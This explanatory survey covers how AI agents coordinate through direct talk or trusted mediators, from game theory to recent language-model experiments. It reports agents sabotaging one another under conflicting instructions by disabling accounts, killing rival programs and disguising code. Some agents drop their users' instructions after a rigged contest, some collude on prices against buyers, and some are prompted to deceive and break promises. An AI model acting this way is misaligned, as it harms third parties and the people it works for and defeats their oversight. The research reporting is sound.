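# Trusted mediators and direct talk as ways of coordinating many AI agents

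## The coordination problem and the three things a mediator can do

Multi-agent coordination is the problem of getting several decision-makers, each with its own goals, to choose actions that fit together. Here the decision-makers are AI agents, systems that choose actions to pursue their own goals or their users'. Agents can coordinate by direct talk, sending each other messages that bind nobody and don't in themselves change anyone's results (economists call this cheap talk). Or they can use a mediator, an outside party that exchanges messages with each agent under a rule fixed in advance and, in some schemes, acts for them. The theory of both comes from game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, and most of it is older than language models.

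In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) had 50 agents, all running the same small GPT model, choose each day between two identical roads. If n of the 50 take a road, the trip takes 20 + 80n/50 minutes, so with an even split everyone's trip takes 60 minutes. When every agent received a tip naming the road that had been less crowded the day before, trips averaged 64 minutes. Adding one sentence, which warned that many drivers would see the same tip and might switch, raised the average to 95 minutes. About 96% of the agents now took the same road, apparently because each expected the others to leave it, and the pattern lasted through all 100 rounds of the game.

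The strength of the effect depends on the model. Claude and Gemini agents shifted in the same direction without all settling on one road, and groups of human drivers stayed near an even split. Varying the messages helped the GPT agents. In groups of 20, trips took 71 minutes when everyone saw only yesterday's travel times, 65 minutes when five agents got the warning instead, and 95 minutes when all 20 got it.

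Markets raise similar problems. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) simulated a market in which assistant agents shop for consumers and service agents sell for competing businesses. The best models came close to optimal welfare only under ideal search conditions. Real markets of this kind are still small. *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (Wahba, 2026) reported in late November that 23% of adults trust generative AI to handle transactions for them, and that AI assistants account for less than 1% of retailers' web traffic.

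Making the agents more sophisticated doesn't reliably help either. In *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, Johnson (2026) had seven small language models compete for a resource that could serve only some of them at a time. When it could serve fewer than about half, diverse models that learned from experience overloaded it more often than a baseline of agents flipping independent, suitably biased coins. With more capacity, those models overloaded it less often than the baseline.

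### Three problems that look alike

In game theory, a game consists of a set of agents, the actions open to each, and a payoff for every agent under every combination of actions. The payoff is a number that measures how good the outcome is for that agent. In the road example, it is travel time with a minus sign. Welfare is the sum of the agents' payoffs. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no agent can gain by changing only its own strategy. The even split between the roads is a Nash equilibrium, since a driver who leaves a road with 25 users becomes the 26th on the other and needs 61.6 minutes instead of 60. The jam, a split of 47 to 3, is not an equilibrium, because a driver on the crowded road needs 95.2 minutes and could cut that to 26.4 by switching alone.

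The GPT agents failed to reach an equilibrium, but even reaching one would not always be enough. Halpern (2008), in *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, points out that when a game has several equilibria, players who meet only once have no way of knowing which one they will play. A game's only equilibrium can also be bad for everybody. Three small games show these difficulties separately. In each table, one agent picks the row and the other picks the column, and the row agent's payoff comes first.

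In a stag hunt, the agents have to settle on the better of two stable outcomes. Halpern describes a group of bargainers who get 2 each if all of them stay at the table; if anyone leaves, the leavers get 1 and those who stayed get 0. With two bargainers the game looks like this:

| | Stay | Leave |
|---|---|---|
| **Stay** | 2, 2 | 0, 1 |
| **Leave** | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |

Both staying is an equilibrium, and so is both leaving. Both leaving is worse for everyone, but it can still happen if the bargainers doubt that others will stay. With two bargainers, staying is the better choice as long as the other stays with probability above one half. With ten, all nine others have to stay. If each stays independently with probability 0.9, all nine stay only 39% of the time, so leaving is the better choice.

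Chicken is a game about who gets the advantage. Suppose two delivery agents reach a loading bay together, and each can press ahead or hold back:

| | Press ahead | Hold back |
|---|---|---|
| **Press ahead** | 0, 0 | 7, 2 |
| **Hold back** | 2, 7 | 6, 6 |

If both agents press ahead, they block each other. If both hold back, they share the bay with a small delay. This gives the highest welfare, but either agent could gain 1 by pressing ahead while the other holds back. In each of the two equilibria without randomness, one agent goes first, and the agents disagree about which it should be. In a third equilibrium, each agent presses ahead with probability 1/3, so they block each other with probability 1/9.

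*Game-Theoretic Recommendations* (Tennenholtz, 2008) describes a milder game similar to chicken. Two agents each choose between a fast and a slow service provider. An agent alone on the fast one gets 6, and an agent alone on the slow one gets 4. If both choose the same provider, each gets half as much, which is 3 on the fast one or 2 on the slow one. As in chicken, the agents need to make different choices, but both prefer the same one, here the fast provider.

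The prisoner's dilemma is harder. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, a comparison of ways to get language models to cooperate, use these payoffs:

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Defect** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

An agent that cooperates gives up 1 point and gives the other agent 2. Defecting earns an agent 1 more point whatever the other does, so mutual defection is the only equilibrium. It yields a total welfare of 2, while mutual cooperation would yield 4. Game theorists call this kind of game a social dilemma. Tewolde and colleagues told six language models to maximise their own points in four such games. The recent models nearly always defected. Only GPT-4o, the oldest, cooperated about half the time in most of the games.

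### What a mediator may do

Mediators differ in how much they can do, and a result about one kind may not hold for another. *The Power of Mediation in an Extended El Farol Game* (2013) distinguishes mediators that only recommend actions, mediators that also collect private reports, and more powerful mediators that act for the players. *Polynomial-Time Optimal Equilibria with a Mediator in Extensive-Form Games* (2022) sorts the many equilibrium concepts in this area by the mediator's power and the form of communication.

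A recommending mediator privately suggests an action to each agent, which the agent may ignore. It therefore works only if each agent wants to follow its suggestion when it expects the others to follow theirs. In the stag hunt, agents would follow a recommendation to stay if everyone knew that everyone had received it. Direct talk might also achieve this. In Tennenholtz's game, the mediator can toss a coin and send one agent to the fast provider and the other to the slow one. Neither agent gains by disobeying, since the one on the fast provider would drop from 6 to 2 and the one on the slow provider from 4 to 3. Each gets 5 on average. If the agents were left to themselves and treated alike, they would have to randomise separately, choosing the fast provider four times in five, and would average 3.6.

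A public coin would work just as well there. In chicken, however, it helps to keep the recommendations private. The mediator can sometimes tell both agents to hold back, and an agent told to do so cannot be sure that the other was told the same, so pressing ahead is risky. Correlated equilibrium, which Robert Aumann introduced in 1974, gives the exact condition for obedience.

Tewolde and colleagues note that neither cheap talk nor correlated recommendations can resolve social dilemmas such as the prisoner's dilemma, because defecting remains the dominant action. An agent that receives a recommendation to cooperate, and believes the other agent will cooperate too, still gets 3 by defecting and 2 by cooperating.

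The next most powerful thing a mediator can do is collect reports from the agents. This matters when the best joint action depends on something only one agent knows, such as how urgent its delivery is. Game theorists call such private information the agent's type. The agent can lie about its type, and it gains by lying if the mediator's rule is badly designed. Myerson (2007) shows this in his Nobel lecture, *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory*, with an example of one seller, one buyer and a single object. The object is worth either $0 or $80 to the seller and either $100 or $20 to the buyer. Each trader knows only its own value and thinks the other's two values are equally likely.

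Suppose the mediator asks for both values and, whenever the buyer's is higher, recommends a sale at the price halfway between them. Consider a seller with a value of $0 who faces an honest buyer. If the seller is also honest, the price is equally likely to be $10 or $50, so the seller's expected profit is $30. If the seller claims $80, there is no sale half the time and the price is $90 the other half, so the expected profit is $45. The seller therefore does better by lying, and by symmetry so does a buyer with a value of $100 who faces an honest seller.

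Myerson's fix makes lying less profitable. When exactly one trader reports being eager (a seller at $0 or a buyer at $100), the sale goes ahead only five times in six, at a price that leaves the eager trader a margin of $20. Two eager traders still always trade at $50. An eager trader now expects $33.33 whether they lie or tell the truth. However, in one meeting out of twelve, a sale that would have benefited both traders does not happen. Myerson shows that some loss of this kind is unavoidable in this example under any plan that treats the two traders alike.

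A scheme is incentive compatible if honesty and obedience are each agent's best choice, given that the others are honest and obedient. In games where agents both report and act, an incentive-compatible mediated scheme is called a communication equilibrium. The mediator in such a scheme can use private information in any of the three games, but because it can still only recommend actions, it cannot give an agent a good enough reason to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma.

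A delegation mediator chooses the action for every agent that has handed over its decision, while the other agents choose for themselves. In the prisoner's dilemma, it can cooperate for both agents if both delegate, and defect for an agent that delegates alone, so delegating carries no risk of exploitation. Rozenfeld and Tennenholtz study mediators of this kind in general terms in *Routing Mediators*. Tewolde and colleagues give the everyday example of drivers who let a navigation system steer their cars and coordinate their routes.

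A delegation mediator's extra power comes from commitment. As *Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) stresses, an agent may decline the mediator's services, but it cannot pretend to delegate and then do something else. A delegation mediator could also coordinate agents in a stag hunt or a game of chicken, but they would give up the final say over their actions to solve a problem that a recommendation can already solve or at least ease.

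### What "trusted" means

Theorists usually write of a "trusted" mediator, meaning only that it follows its rule and that the agents know the rule beforehand. Tennenholtz describes a mediator that cannot punish or force anyone. Its only source of power is that agents can count on it to do what it has committed to do.

The mediator also has no stake in the outcome. *The Value of Mediation in Long Cheap Talk* (2023) assumes that the mediator has no incentives, so it can never profit by departing from its strategy. A shopping platform that earns a commission from one of the sellers would not qualify.

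Finally, the mediator keeps messages private. A leak can make a scheme fail even if the mediator does everything else correctly. Suppose the seller in Myerson's repaired plan learns, before reporting, that the buyer has reported being eager. An eager seller gets $50 by reporting honestly but expects five sixths of $80, about $67, by claiming a value of $80, so honesty is no longer its best choice.

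These conditions don't ensure that the rule is a good one. A mediator that faithfully carries out a rule that always favours one agent still counts as trusted. The agents also don't have to trust each other, which is much of the reason for having a mediator.

Often there is no trusted mediator. Johnson notes that small devices cannot keep calling a central coordinator because of their limited batteries and the risk of delays, failures and attacks. *Multi-agent coordination via communication partitions* (2025) presents cheap talk as the alternative when no trusted mediator is available, and Halpern reviews when agents can reproduce a mediator's effects by talking only among themselves.

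### Orchestrators, and how to compare arrangements

Many current AI systems have an orchestrator, a central model that splits a task, assigns the parts to other agents and combines their results. An orchestrator is not a mediator in this sense. The agents under it share a goal, so none of them gains by misreporting what it knows or ignoring its assignment. The conditions for honesty and obedience, which take up most of the theory of mediation, are therefore unnecessary. The remaining risks are mistakes, lost information and duplicated work.

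*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), by Lewis Hammond and colleagues, makes the same distinction, calling a failure to cooperate "miscoordination" when the agents share a goal and "conflict" when their goals differ. An experiment in which an orchestrator improves a team's work is therefore weak evidence that a mediator would succeed among rivals. The distinction can blur in practice. For instance, an orchestrator that hires other companies' agents faces a mediator's problem.

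Three criteria matter most in comparing talk, mediators and orchestrators: welfare, manipulability and ease of oversight. Welfare is the easiest to measure, but a total can hide who is worse off. When Ezaki and colleagues put 15 agents and 5 people on the same two roads, the agents' trips averaged 80 minutes and the people's 44. Manipulability is how much an arrangement lets anyone gain by deceit, whether one agent that lies, several that deviate together, or an outsider who compromises the mediator. Ease of oversight is how readily the people responsible for the agents can see what the agents have arranged, and stop or correct it.

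These criteria can conflict. Myerson's plan reduces welfare somewhat to remove the gain from lying. Privacy keeps agents honest with a mediator, but it also hides their messages from a human supervisor unless the rule lets the supervisor read them.

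## What agents achieve by talking directly to each other

Cheap talk, which is communication that doesn't change the payoffs, can still change the outcome because the listener may act on it. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) argues that such messages can be believable but don't always lead players to an efficient equilibrium, contrary to two common views among economists. According to the paper, a message's credibility depends on what the speaker stands to gain if the listener believes it.

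### When a free message is believable

For example, a job applicant may know whether her ability is high or low, while the firm considers the two equally likely. The firm has one demanding job and one undemanding job. If she prefers the job that suits her ability, she has no reason to lie, and the firm can place her correctly based on what she tells it. If the demanding job pays so well that she wants it regardless of her ability, she will always claim high ability, and the firm will learn nothing from her claim.

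Many cases fall in between. Suppose ability can lie anywhere from 0 to 1 with equal probability, and the applicant always wants the firm to think her 0.1 better than she is. Exact figures are useless because she would add 0.1 to hers, and if the firm learned to subtract 0.1, she would add 0.2. But she can still communicate with two vaguer words, "low" for below 0.3 and "high" for above it. The firm then assumes an average ability of 0.15 or 0.65. An applicant at exactly 0.3 wants the firm to think she is at 0.4, which is halfway between the two, so she doesn't mind which word she uses. Applicants below 0.3 prefer "low" and those above prefer "high", so everyone tells the truth.

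Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel analysed models of this kind in 1982. The more the speaker wants to exaggerate, the less her messages can convey, and in this example they convey nothing once she wants to exaggerate by 0.25 or more. A mediator can sometimes get information across where public talk can't, as *When Is Mediated Communication Possible?* (2026) shows for one class of games.

Talk can fail even when the speaker has no reason to lie. If the firm ignores whatever the applicant says, she has no reason to say anything meaningful, and if what she says is meaningless, the firm is right to ignore it. Game theorists call this a babbling equilibrium, and every cheap-talk game has one. Farrell and Rabin find it implausible among people who share a language, because listeners normally start from the ordinary meaning of the words and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it. Language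 models probably start from the ordinary meaning too, because they learn from human text.

Farrell and Rabin propose two tests for messages in which agents state their plans. A message is self-signalling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it only when it is true. It is self-committing if the speaker does best to carry it out once the listener believes it. When two people want to eat together and don't mind where, "I'm going to the second restaurant" passes both tests, so they can coordinate by talking.

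In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, a promise to cooperate isn't credible. An agent that plans to defect also wants the other to cooperate, so it would make the same promise. Defecting always gives an agent a higher payoff, so it has no reason to keep the promise even if the other agent believes it. People often cooperate in such games, but they behave as if they value mutual cooperation for its own sake, which changes the payoffs so that the game is no longer a prisoner's dilemma.

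The stag hunt is more controversial. Robert Aumann raised an objection using a version with these payoffs:

| | Stag | Rabbits |
|---|---|---|
| **Stag** | 9, 9 | 0, 8 |
| **Rabbits** | 8, 0 | 7, 7 |

"I'll hunt stag" is self-committing here, because if the partner believes it, the speaker does best to hunt stag. But it isn't self-signalling, because a hunter who plans to catch rabbits would say it too. That hunter gets 8 if the partner hunts stag and 7 otherwise. Aumann concluded that talk achieves nothing in this game. Farrell and Rabin take his argument seriously but suspect that talk would help a good deal. Aumann's objection also depends on the exact payoffs. In the bargaining game described earlier, anyone who leaves gets 1 whatever the others do, so an agent that plans to leave gains nothing by promising to stay.

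Talk can also fail when both agents send credible messages that conflict. In the game with a fast and a slow service provider, each agent may announce that it is taking the fast one. Either message would settle who gets it if the other agent stayed silent. In one experiment, people playing a similar game coordinated much better when only one player could talk than when both could. More rounds of talk limit the loss. Rabin showed that, with enough rounds, each player can expect at least its payoff in the other's favourite equilibrium, since at worst it can give in and let the other choose. In the provider game, that payoff is 4.

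### Finding the better equilibrium

Madmoun and Lahlou (2025), in *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, had four agents, each running on a different language model, play a stag hunt for three rounds. If all four hunted stag, each got 10 points. Otherwise, those hunting stag got nothing and those hunting hare got 3. Hunting stag is therefore the better choice only if an agent thinks there is more than a 30% chance that the other three will too. The cooperation rate was 0% without messages and 96.7% when each agent could first broadcast one word. (One version of the paper gives 48.3%, apparently half the true rate, since the same table lists 50% for groups that earned the maximum payoff.) In cooperative rounds, 73% of the messages were "stag". Words that don't name an action, like "together", worked less well.

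This is an easy case for talk, because a hare hunter gets 3 whatever the others do and has nothing to gain by luring them to the stag. *Byzantine Cheap Talk* (El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou, 2026) tested the same game with an agent that lied anyway. In groups without a liar, all four agents hunted stag in 77% of rounds. That is impossible when one agent always announces "stag" and hunts hare, so the useful measure is how quickly the others protect themselves by switching to hare. They hunted stag 98% of the time in the first round, 43% in the second and 38% in the fifth. On average they earned 1.5 points a round, half of what hunting hare would have guaranteed. The loss fell mostly on the Llama and Qwen agents, which tended to keep hunting stag.

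Agents also cooperated far less when they knew that some messages were hidden from them. When the prompt explained that each agent could see only its two neighbours' messages, the whole group cooperated in 5% of rounds. When the prompt didn't mention that messages were hidden, the whole group cooperated in every round. El Mir and colleagues attribute the difference to suspicion about the unseen players, since the missing information did no harm by itself. But the second prompt also left out the number of players, which may explain part of the difference.

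*Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (Lorè, Zhu and Heydari, 2026) comes closer to testing Aumann's objection. In its stag hunt, a defector gets 3 if its partner cooperates and 1 if its partner defects, so an agent that plans to defect has a reason to say it will cooperate. Four small open models played this game and three others for ten rounds, under six different cover stories. The main measure was how often an agent changed its action from one round to the next. Letting each agent send one sentence before acting cut this from 63.8% to 18.9%. Talk made play significantly steadier in 71 of the 96 combinations of model, game and story, and less steady in five. Steady play could mean steady defection, but average payoffs rose in all four games.

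Some of this effect has little to do with strategy. Without messages, the Qwen and Granite agents changed their action more than 90% of the time, even in a game where cooperating is best whatever the partner does. These two models account for most of the average improvement. The researchers replayed recorded games with irrelevant text in place of the partner's message. In Qwen, the irrelevant text reduced expected switching by 7.4 percentage points, compared with 12.9 for the real message. In Falcon, the irrelevant text reduced switching as much as the real message did.

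Talking doesn't always help agents cooperate. In *When Numbers Start Talking*, Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o agents cooperative or selfish personalities and compared games in which they could exchange messages in English with games in which they couldn't. In a single round of snowdrift, a game similar to chicken, the personalities determined how much the agents cooperated, and messages made no visible difference. In a single round of stag hunt, messages reduced cooperation when a cooperative agent met a selfish one.

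### Dilemmas that repeat

Madmoun and Lahlou also had OpenAI models contribute tokens to a common pot, and talk raised cooperation from 0% to 100%. This result doesn't contradict the theory of social dilemmas, because the agents lost nothing by contributing. The game multiplied the pot by four and divided it among four players, so every token came back to its contributor in full, and the agents only had to agree to contribute.

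Repetition changes the prisoner's dilemma because agents can punish a defection later. *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube, 2026) used payoffs of 3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and 5 and 0 when only one agent defects. With these payoffs, the threat of defecting forever after a betrayal makes cooperation an equilibrium if the chance of another round is at least 50%, and the prompt gave it as 70%. Cooperation was therefore an equilibrium that agents could agree on by talking. To make the game harder, the researchers reversed 10% of actions at random, so an agent couldn't tell an accidental defection from a deliberate one.

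All agents ran on Gemma 3, a model with 12 billion parameters, and each game lasted 30 rounds. In one game without messages, two agents with neutral instructions retaliated out of step until both stopped cooperating. In a game with messages, an agent that was defecting wrote that it hoped both could cooperate from then on, and they soon did. Overall, the probability that a neutral agent returned to cooperation after mutual defection was 0.22 with messages and 0.09 without.

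Agents instructed to deceive broke 84% of their promises to cooperate. Their partners stopped trusting them, and both sides got low payoffs. In a simulated population where types with higher payoffs spread, talk usually eliminated the deceivers.

Partners can do this only if they can punish the liar alone. In a second game, four agents chose each round between harvesting apples and cleaning up pollution. Cleaning earned nothing, but too little of it shrank everyone's harvest. Here are the average payoffs per round when one deceptive agent joined three with instructions to be benevolent:

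| | Silence | Messages |
|---|---|---|
| **Deceptive agent** | 3.76 | 7.13 |
| **Each benevolent agent** | 2.14 | 1.38 |
| **Whole group** | 10.18 | 11.27 |

The deceiver promised to clean in 43% of the rounds in which it actually harvested, and the honest agents cleaned more than they did without messages. Total welfare rose, although three of the four agents lost about a third of their income. In groups with no deceiver, messages slightly lowered total welfare because agents cleaned more than necessary. The researchers assigned these personalities in the prompt, so the experiment shows what a deceiver can do by talking but gives little evidence of how often agents would choose to deceive.

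### Agreements that agents fail to keep

An agreement can fail without bad faith. In *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (Yao, Zou and Hawkins, 2026), two agents buy from a shared stock of resources to complete private projects. They exchange up to five messages each and then place their orders at the same time. If together they order more of a resource than there is, both get nothing. Each pair plays four rounds. The researchers kept only scenarios that every model could solve on its own with full information, so any shortfall had to come from the interaction.

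Pairs of agents did much better when they could talk. When their goals conflicted most, they achieved 18.0% of the best possible joint reward without messages and 63.2% with them. When their goals were fully compatible, they achieved 56.8% without messages and 87.2% with them. Even agents with compatible goals need to talk, because each may have several good plans, not all of which fit with the other agent's plans.

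The remaining gap came from several kinds of failure. Two of the three models, GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash, did worse when one partner lost its memory between rounds. Pairs also stuck to early plans, repeating the same orders after 29% of rounds with acceptable but suboptimal results. In one round out of eight, the two agents asked for equal amounts of a resource, and nearly half of those rounds fell short of the optimum because the projects had different needs.

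In the last type of failure, agents forgot or dropped an agreement. A language model that reviewed the transcripts found this in 42% of the rounds in which the agents ordered too much. Some agents proposed a split and then worked out a plan from scratch when ordering. Others switched to a plan that looked better for themselves. Over-ordering leaves both agents with nothing, so an agent that breaks an agreement this way also hurts itself. Most of these cases therefore look more like mistakes than betrayals.

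Showing both agents all the projects in advance improved their results, but they still didn't reliably carry out good plans together. With this information, a pair of GPT-5 mini and Qwen raised its joint reward from 79.6% to 85.3% of the maximum, and equal splits that hurt the pair almost disappeared. However, the pair reached the best outcome no more often than before, held on to poor plans twice as often, and abandoned agreements at nearly the same rate.

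### Larger groups and shared evidence

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) covers larger groups and mostly newer models. In one experiment, 45 agents running Claude Mythos Preview searched 15 open-source projects for security flaws and shared their findings on a forum. They found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, the units of text that a model processes. Independent agents, each assigned a section of code, found 21 flaws using 6.5 million tokens. About half of the flaws the group found were outside the core code that the independent agents were assigned, and within the core code the two methods used about the same number of tokens per flaw. Being free to choose where to search may therefore have helped the group as much as the forum did.

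Agents find it harder to produce work that must fit together. Anthropic had groups of 10 to 80 agents spend 12 hours building a text-based fantasy game, again with a forum, and all the games were bad. Agents running two older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, proposed hundreds of code changes that conflicted with each other and never made it into the game. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents avoided such conflicts mainly by keeping to their own files. Only Sonnet 5 agents regularly worked on each other's files and still got most of their changes accepted. Assigning roles or appointing a chief executive made little difference.

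Copies of one model also tend to have the same idea at the same time. In an early version of the game project, 18 of 30 agents gave their branch of the code the same name. In another experiment, each agent had to create something impressive, and over half chose one of two kinds of program, even though they could have discussed their choices. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma with messages, the agents settled on the same strategy and all defected at the same time. Predicting what the others will do doesn't help if every agent then makes the same adjustment, as with the warning about crowded roads.

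Agents can also pool evidence by talking. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a choice between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts that all four knew favoured the worse option, while other facts, each known to only one agent, showed that the other option was better. After discussion, a majority voted for the better option in about 85% of cases when the agents ran on Mythos 5, and in 17% to 36% with the other models. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. Groups running on the other models did worse than a coin toss because discussion didn't overcome the misleading facts they shared. The same happens in human groups, where people often fail to mention what only they know, or don't press it once the others agree.

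Another experiment tested whether agents are too quick to believe what they are told. A listener made 10 to 15 decisions, such as which route to take, based on partly overlapping reports from four scripted scouts. One scout lied at a fixed rate, and the listener's instructions did not mention that a source might be unreliable. The listener could catch the liar only by noticing contradictions. At higher rates of lying, Mythos 5 stayed near 85% accuracy, while the Sonnet models fell to 62%.

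Anthropic points out that these two weaknesses call for opposite remedies. A more sceptical agent resists the liar but may also dismiss the one colleague who holds the decisive fact. Mythos 5 did best in both experiments, so the trade-off isn't absolute. Anthropic suggests that institutions, in addition to better judgement, may help, because agents don't yet have an equivalent of the reputations and courts that deter people from lying.

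### Agents with conflicting instructions

The same study includes a conflict that no agent knew about at the start. Three copies of a model had instructions to translate the same Python program, each into a different language. They had four hours and full access to the machine where the program ran. Anthropic ran 120 episodes per model.

Whichever model they ran, the agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose and began sabotaging each other. They disabled each other's accounts, wrote scripts that repeatedly shut down rival programs, and disguised their own code as another agent's. An episode counted as settled by force if one agent locked the others out, by passivity if all but one gave up, and by truce if all of them agreed on a way to end it. With Mythos 5, 98% of episodes ended in a truce, while most episodes with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or were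 never settled.

The truces depended on agents talking to each other through notes in the code or in shared files. In these notes, they apologised, explained that they had conflicting instructions, and asked for a human to decide. They also removed their malicious code. The experiment had no version in which agents couldn't leave notes, so it doesn't show how much the notes contributed. All the models could leave notes, but only some used them to make peace. Some Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 agents negotiated only after locking the others out.

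In several Mythos 5 episodes, the agents agreed to hold a performance contest between the languages. In one, the agent assigned to Rust looked for criteria that would seem neutral but probably favour Rust. The losers accepted the result and handed over the program. This ended the fight, but two agents dropped their users' instructions because of a deal the users had no part in.

### Agreements at other people's expense

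Price-fixing is the clearest case in which successful talk does harm. Anthropic placed three to eight agents in a market where each paid the same wholesale cost, set its own price and aimed to maximise its own profit. Sellers in such a market normally undercut each other until prices fall close to cost. Given a private channel, the agents began colluding almost immediately, and by the third round they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. If welfare means the sum of the agents' payoffs, this collusion counts as a success, because the sum excludes the buyers, who pay the higher prices.

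An invitation to collude is only partly credible in theory. Farrell and Rabin consider two firms that compete repeatedly, and one proposes that both cut output. The proposal can be self-committing if each firm expects the other to retaliate against cheating. But it isn't self-signalling, because a firm that plans to cheat also wants its rival to cut back. Farrell and Rabin still think antitrust law is right to be wary of such talk, and experiments with people generally support this view.

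Anthropic's sellers still colluded after losing their channel for talking. They could see each other's prices on a public board, and they matched them to the penny. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (Yao, Chen and Zhang, 2026) studied silent cooperation between Gemini Pro agents bidding for shares of a resource. With two bidders, each makes a profit of 0.50 at the equilibrium bid of 0.5. If both bid 0.1, each still gets half the resource but makes 0.90, and the seller's revenue drops from 1.0 to 0.2. Agents that aimed only at the current round's profit bid at the equilibrium. They moved to low bids when the prompt explained the advantage of bidding low together and suggested how to signal and punish. In larger groups, the agents cooperated if they could see each other's bids, but not if they saw only the total. Preventing collusion may therefore depend as much on what agents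 can observe about each other as on whether they can talk.

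## Mediators that only recommend: correlated equilibrium

A mediator that only recommends actions spares agents the negotiating that direct talk involves, but it has to choose recommendations they will want to follow. Aumann (1974), in *Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies*, introduced correlated equilibrium, the concept that describes when agents will want to follow them.

### The obedience condition

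The mediator first announces a probability distribution over joint actions, where a joint action specifies what every agent does. It then draws one joint action at random and tells each agent only its own part. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if each agent does best to obey, provided the others obey. Aumann (1987), in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*, writes this as a list of inequalities. For every agent, every action a that the mediator may recommend to it, and every alternative b:

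Σ p(a, s) × [u(a, s) − u(b, s)] ≥ 0

Here s stands for the other agents' actions, and the sum runs over every possible s. The mediator picks a for this agent and s for the others with probability p(a, s), and u is the agent's payoff. The bracket is what the agent gains by playing a instead of b when the others play s, so the inequality means that switching from a to b doesn't raise the agent's payoff on average. Every Nash equilibrium satisfies these inequalities, as the special case in which the agents choose independently.

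The mediator loses nothing by sending only the recommended action. If an agent would hold back after either of two messages, it would also hold back if it knew only that the mediator had sent one of them. Extra information can't make an agent more willing to obey, and it may give the agent a reason to disobey.

In the game of chicken at the loading bay, two agents get 6 each if both hold back and nothing if both press ahead. If only one presses ahead, it gets 7 and the other gets 2. Suppose the mediator tells both to hold back with probability 1/2, only the first to press ahead with probability 1/4, and only the second to press ahead with probability 1/4. It never tells both to press ahead.

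An agent told to press ahead knows that the other has been told to hold back, so it gets 7 by obeying and 6 by disobeying. An agent is told to hold back three times in four, and in two of those three cases the other agent is told the same. By obeying, it expects 2/3 × 6 + 1/3 × 2 = 4.67. By pressing ahead, it expects 2/3 × 7 + 1/3 × 0, which is also 4.67, so it gains nothing by disobeying. The game is symmetric, so the same holds for the other agent. Before receiving a recommendation, each agent expects 5.25, so expected total welfare is 10.5.

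No correlated equilibrium of this game does better. An agent that disobeys a recommendation to hold back gains 1 if the other holds back and loses 2 if the other presses ahead. It therefore has reason to obey only if "both hold back" is at most twice as likely as "the other goes alone". This limit applies to both agents, so they can both hold back at most half the time. That outcome is worth 12 and the next best is worth 9, so the maximum expected value is 10.5.

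Several ways of playing the game compare as follows:

| | Both hold back | One presses ahead | Both press ahead | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Nash, one agent always first** | 0 | 1 | 0 | 9 |
| **Nash, independent randomising** | 4/9 | 4/9 | 1/9 | 9.33 |
| **Aumann's recommendations** | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 10 |
| **Best recommendations** | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 10.5 |
| **Worst recommendations that agents would still follow** | 0 | 4/5 | 1/5 | 7.2 |

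An agent told to hold back under the best scheme expects 4.67, the same as in the randomised Nash equilibrium, because in both cases there is a 1/3 chance that the other agent presses ahead. The improvement comes from the agent told to press ahead, which now always finds the bay clear.

The best scheme also has no margin for error, because an agent told to hold back is indifferent between obeying and disobeying. Aumann uses the same game with probabilities of one third each, which lowers total welfare by 0.5 but gives each agent a definite reason to obey. An agent told to hold back expects 4 if it obeys and 3.5 if it doesn't.

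### Why the signals must be private

If the mediator announced both recommendations publicly, each agent would press ahead whenever it heard "both hold back", and the most valuable outcome would no longer occur.

The same applies to any public signal. Once both agents have seen it, neither knows anything the other doesn't, so their strategies must form a Nash equilibrium of the original game if neither is to gain by deviating. The signal can only select which equilibrium they play. A traffic light that lets each agent go first half the time is fair, but its total is 9, and no mixture of the equilibrium totals (9, 9 and 9.33) can exceed 9.33. Open talk has the same limit in this game because both agents know the whole conversation when they act. Under further assumptions, cryptographic protocols can sometimes give agents private, correlated signals without a mediator.

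A leak to one agent is worse for the other than a public announcement. Suppose the first agent secretly sees both recommendations in the best scheme, and presses ahead whenever both agents are told to hold back. Its expected payoff rises from 5.25 to 5.75, while the second agent's falls from 5.25 to 3.25. The second agent can't protect itself even if it knows about the leak, because whenever it is told to hold back, the first is certain to press ahead, and holding back is still the second agent's best choice.

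### How much recommendations can add

In *On the Value of Correlation*, Ashlagi, Monderer and Tennenholtz (2008) measure the benefit of a recommending mediator by dividing the welfare of the best correlated equilibrium by that of the best Nash equilibrium. They call this ratio the mediation value and compute it for games without negative payoffs. For the loading bay, it is 10.5 / 9.33, or 1.125.

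Ashlagi and colleagues prove that when two agents have two actions each, the ratio of the best total payoff in a correlated equilibrium to the best total in a Nash equilibrium never exceeds 4/3. They approach this limit with a family of games similar to chicken. In one of them, two Nash equilibria each give one agent 99 and the other 1, with a different agent favored in each. A third outcome gives both agents 98, and the fourth gives both nothing. The best Nash equilibrium has a total of 100. If the mediator recommends each of the first three outcomes a third of the time, the average total is 132.

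With a third agent, or a third action for one of two agents, the ratio has no upper limit. For example, three agents each choose one of two servers. The first server yields 1,000 to a lone user, 10 each to two users, and nothing if all three use it. The second always yields 1 to each user. The total is highest, at 1,002, when one agent has the first server to itself. But this is not a Nash equilibrium, because either of the other agents could switch to the first server and get 10 instead of 1. In the best Nash equilibrium, two agents share the first server, and the total is 21.

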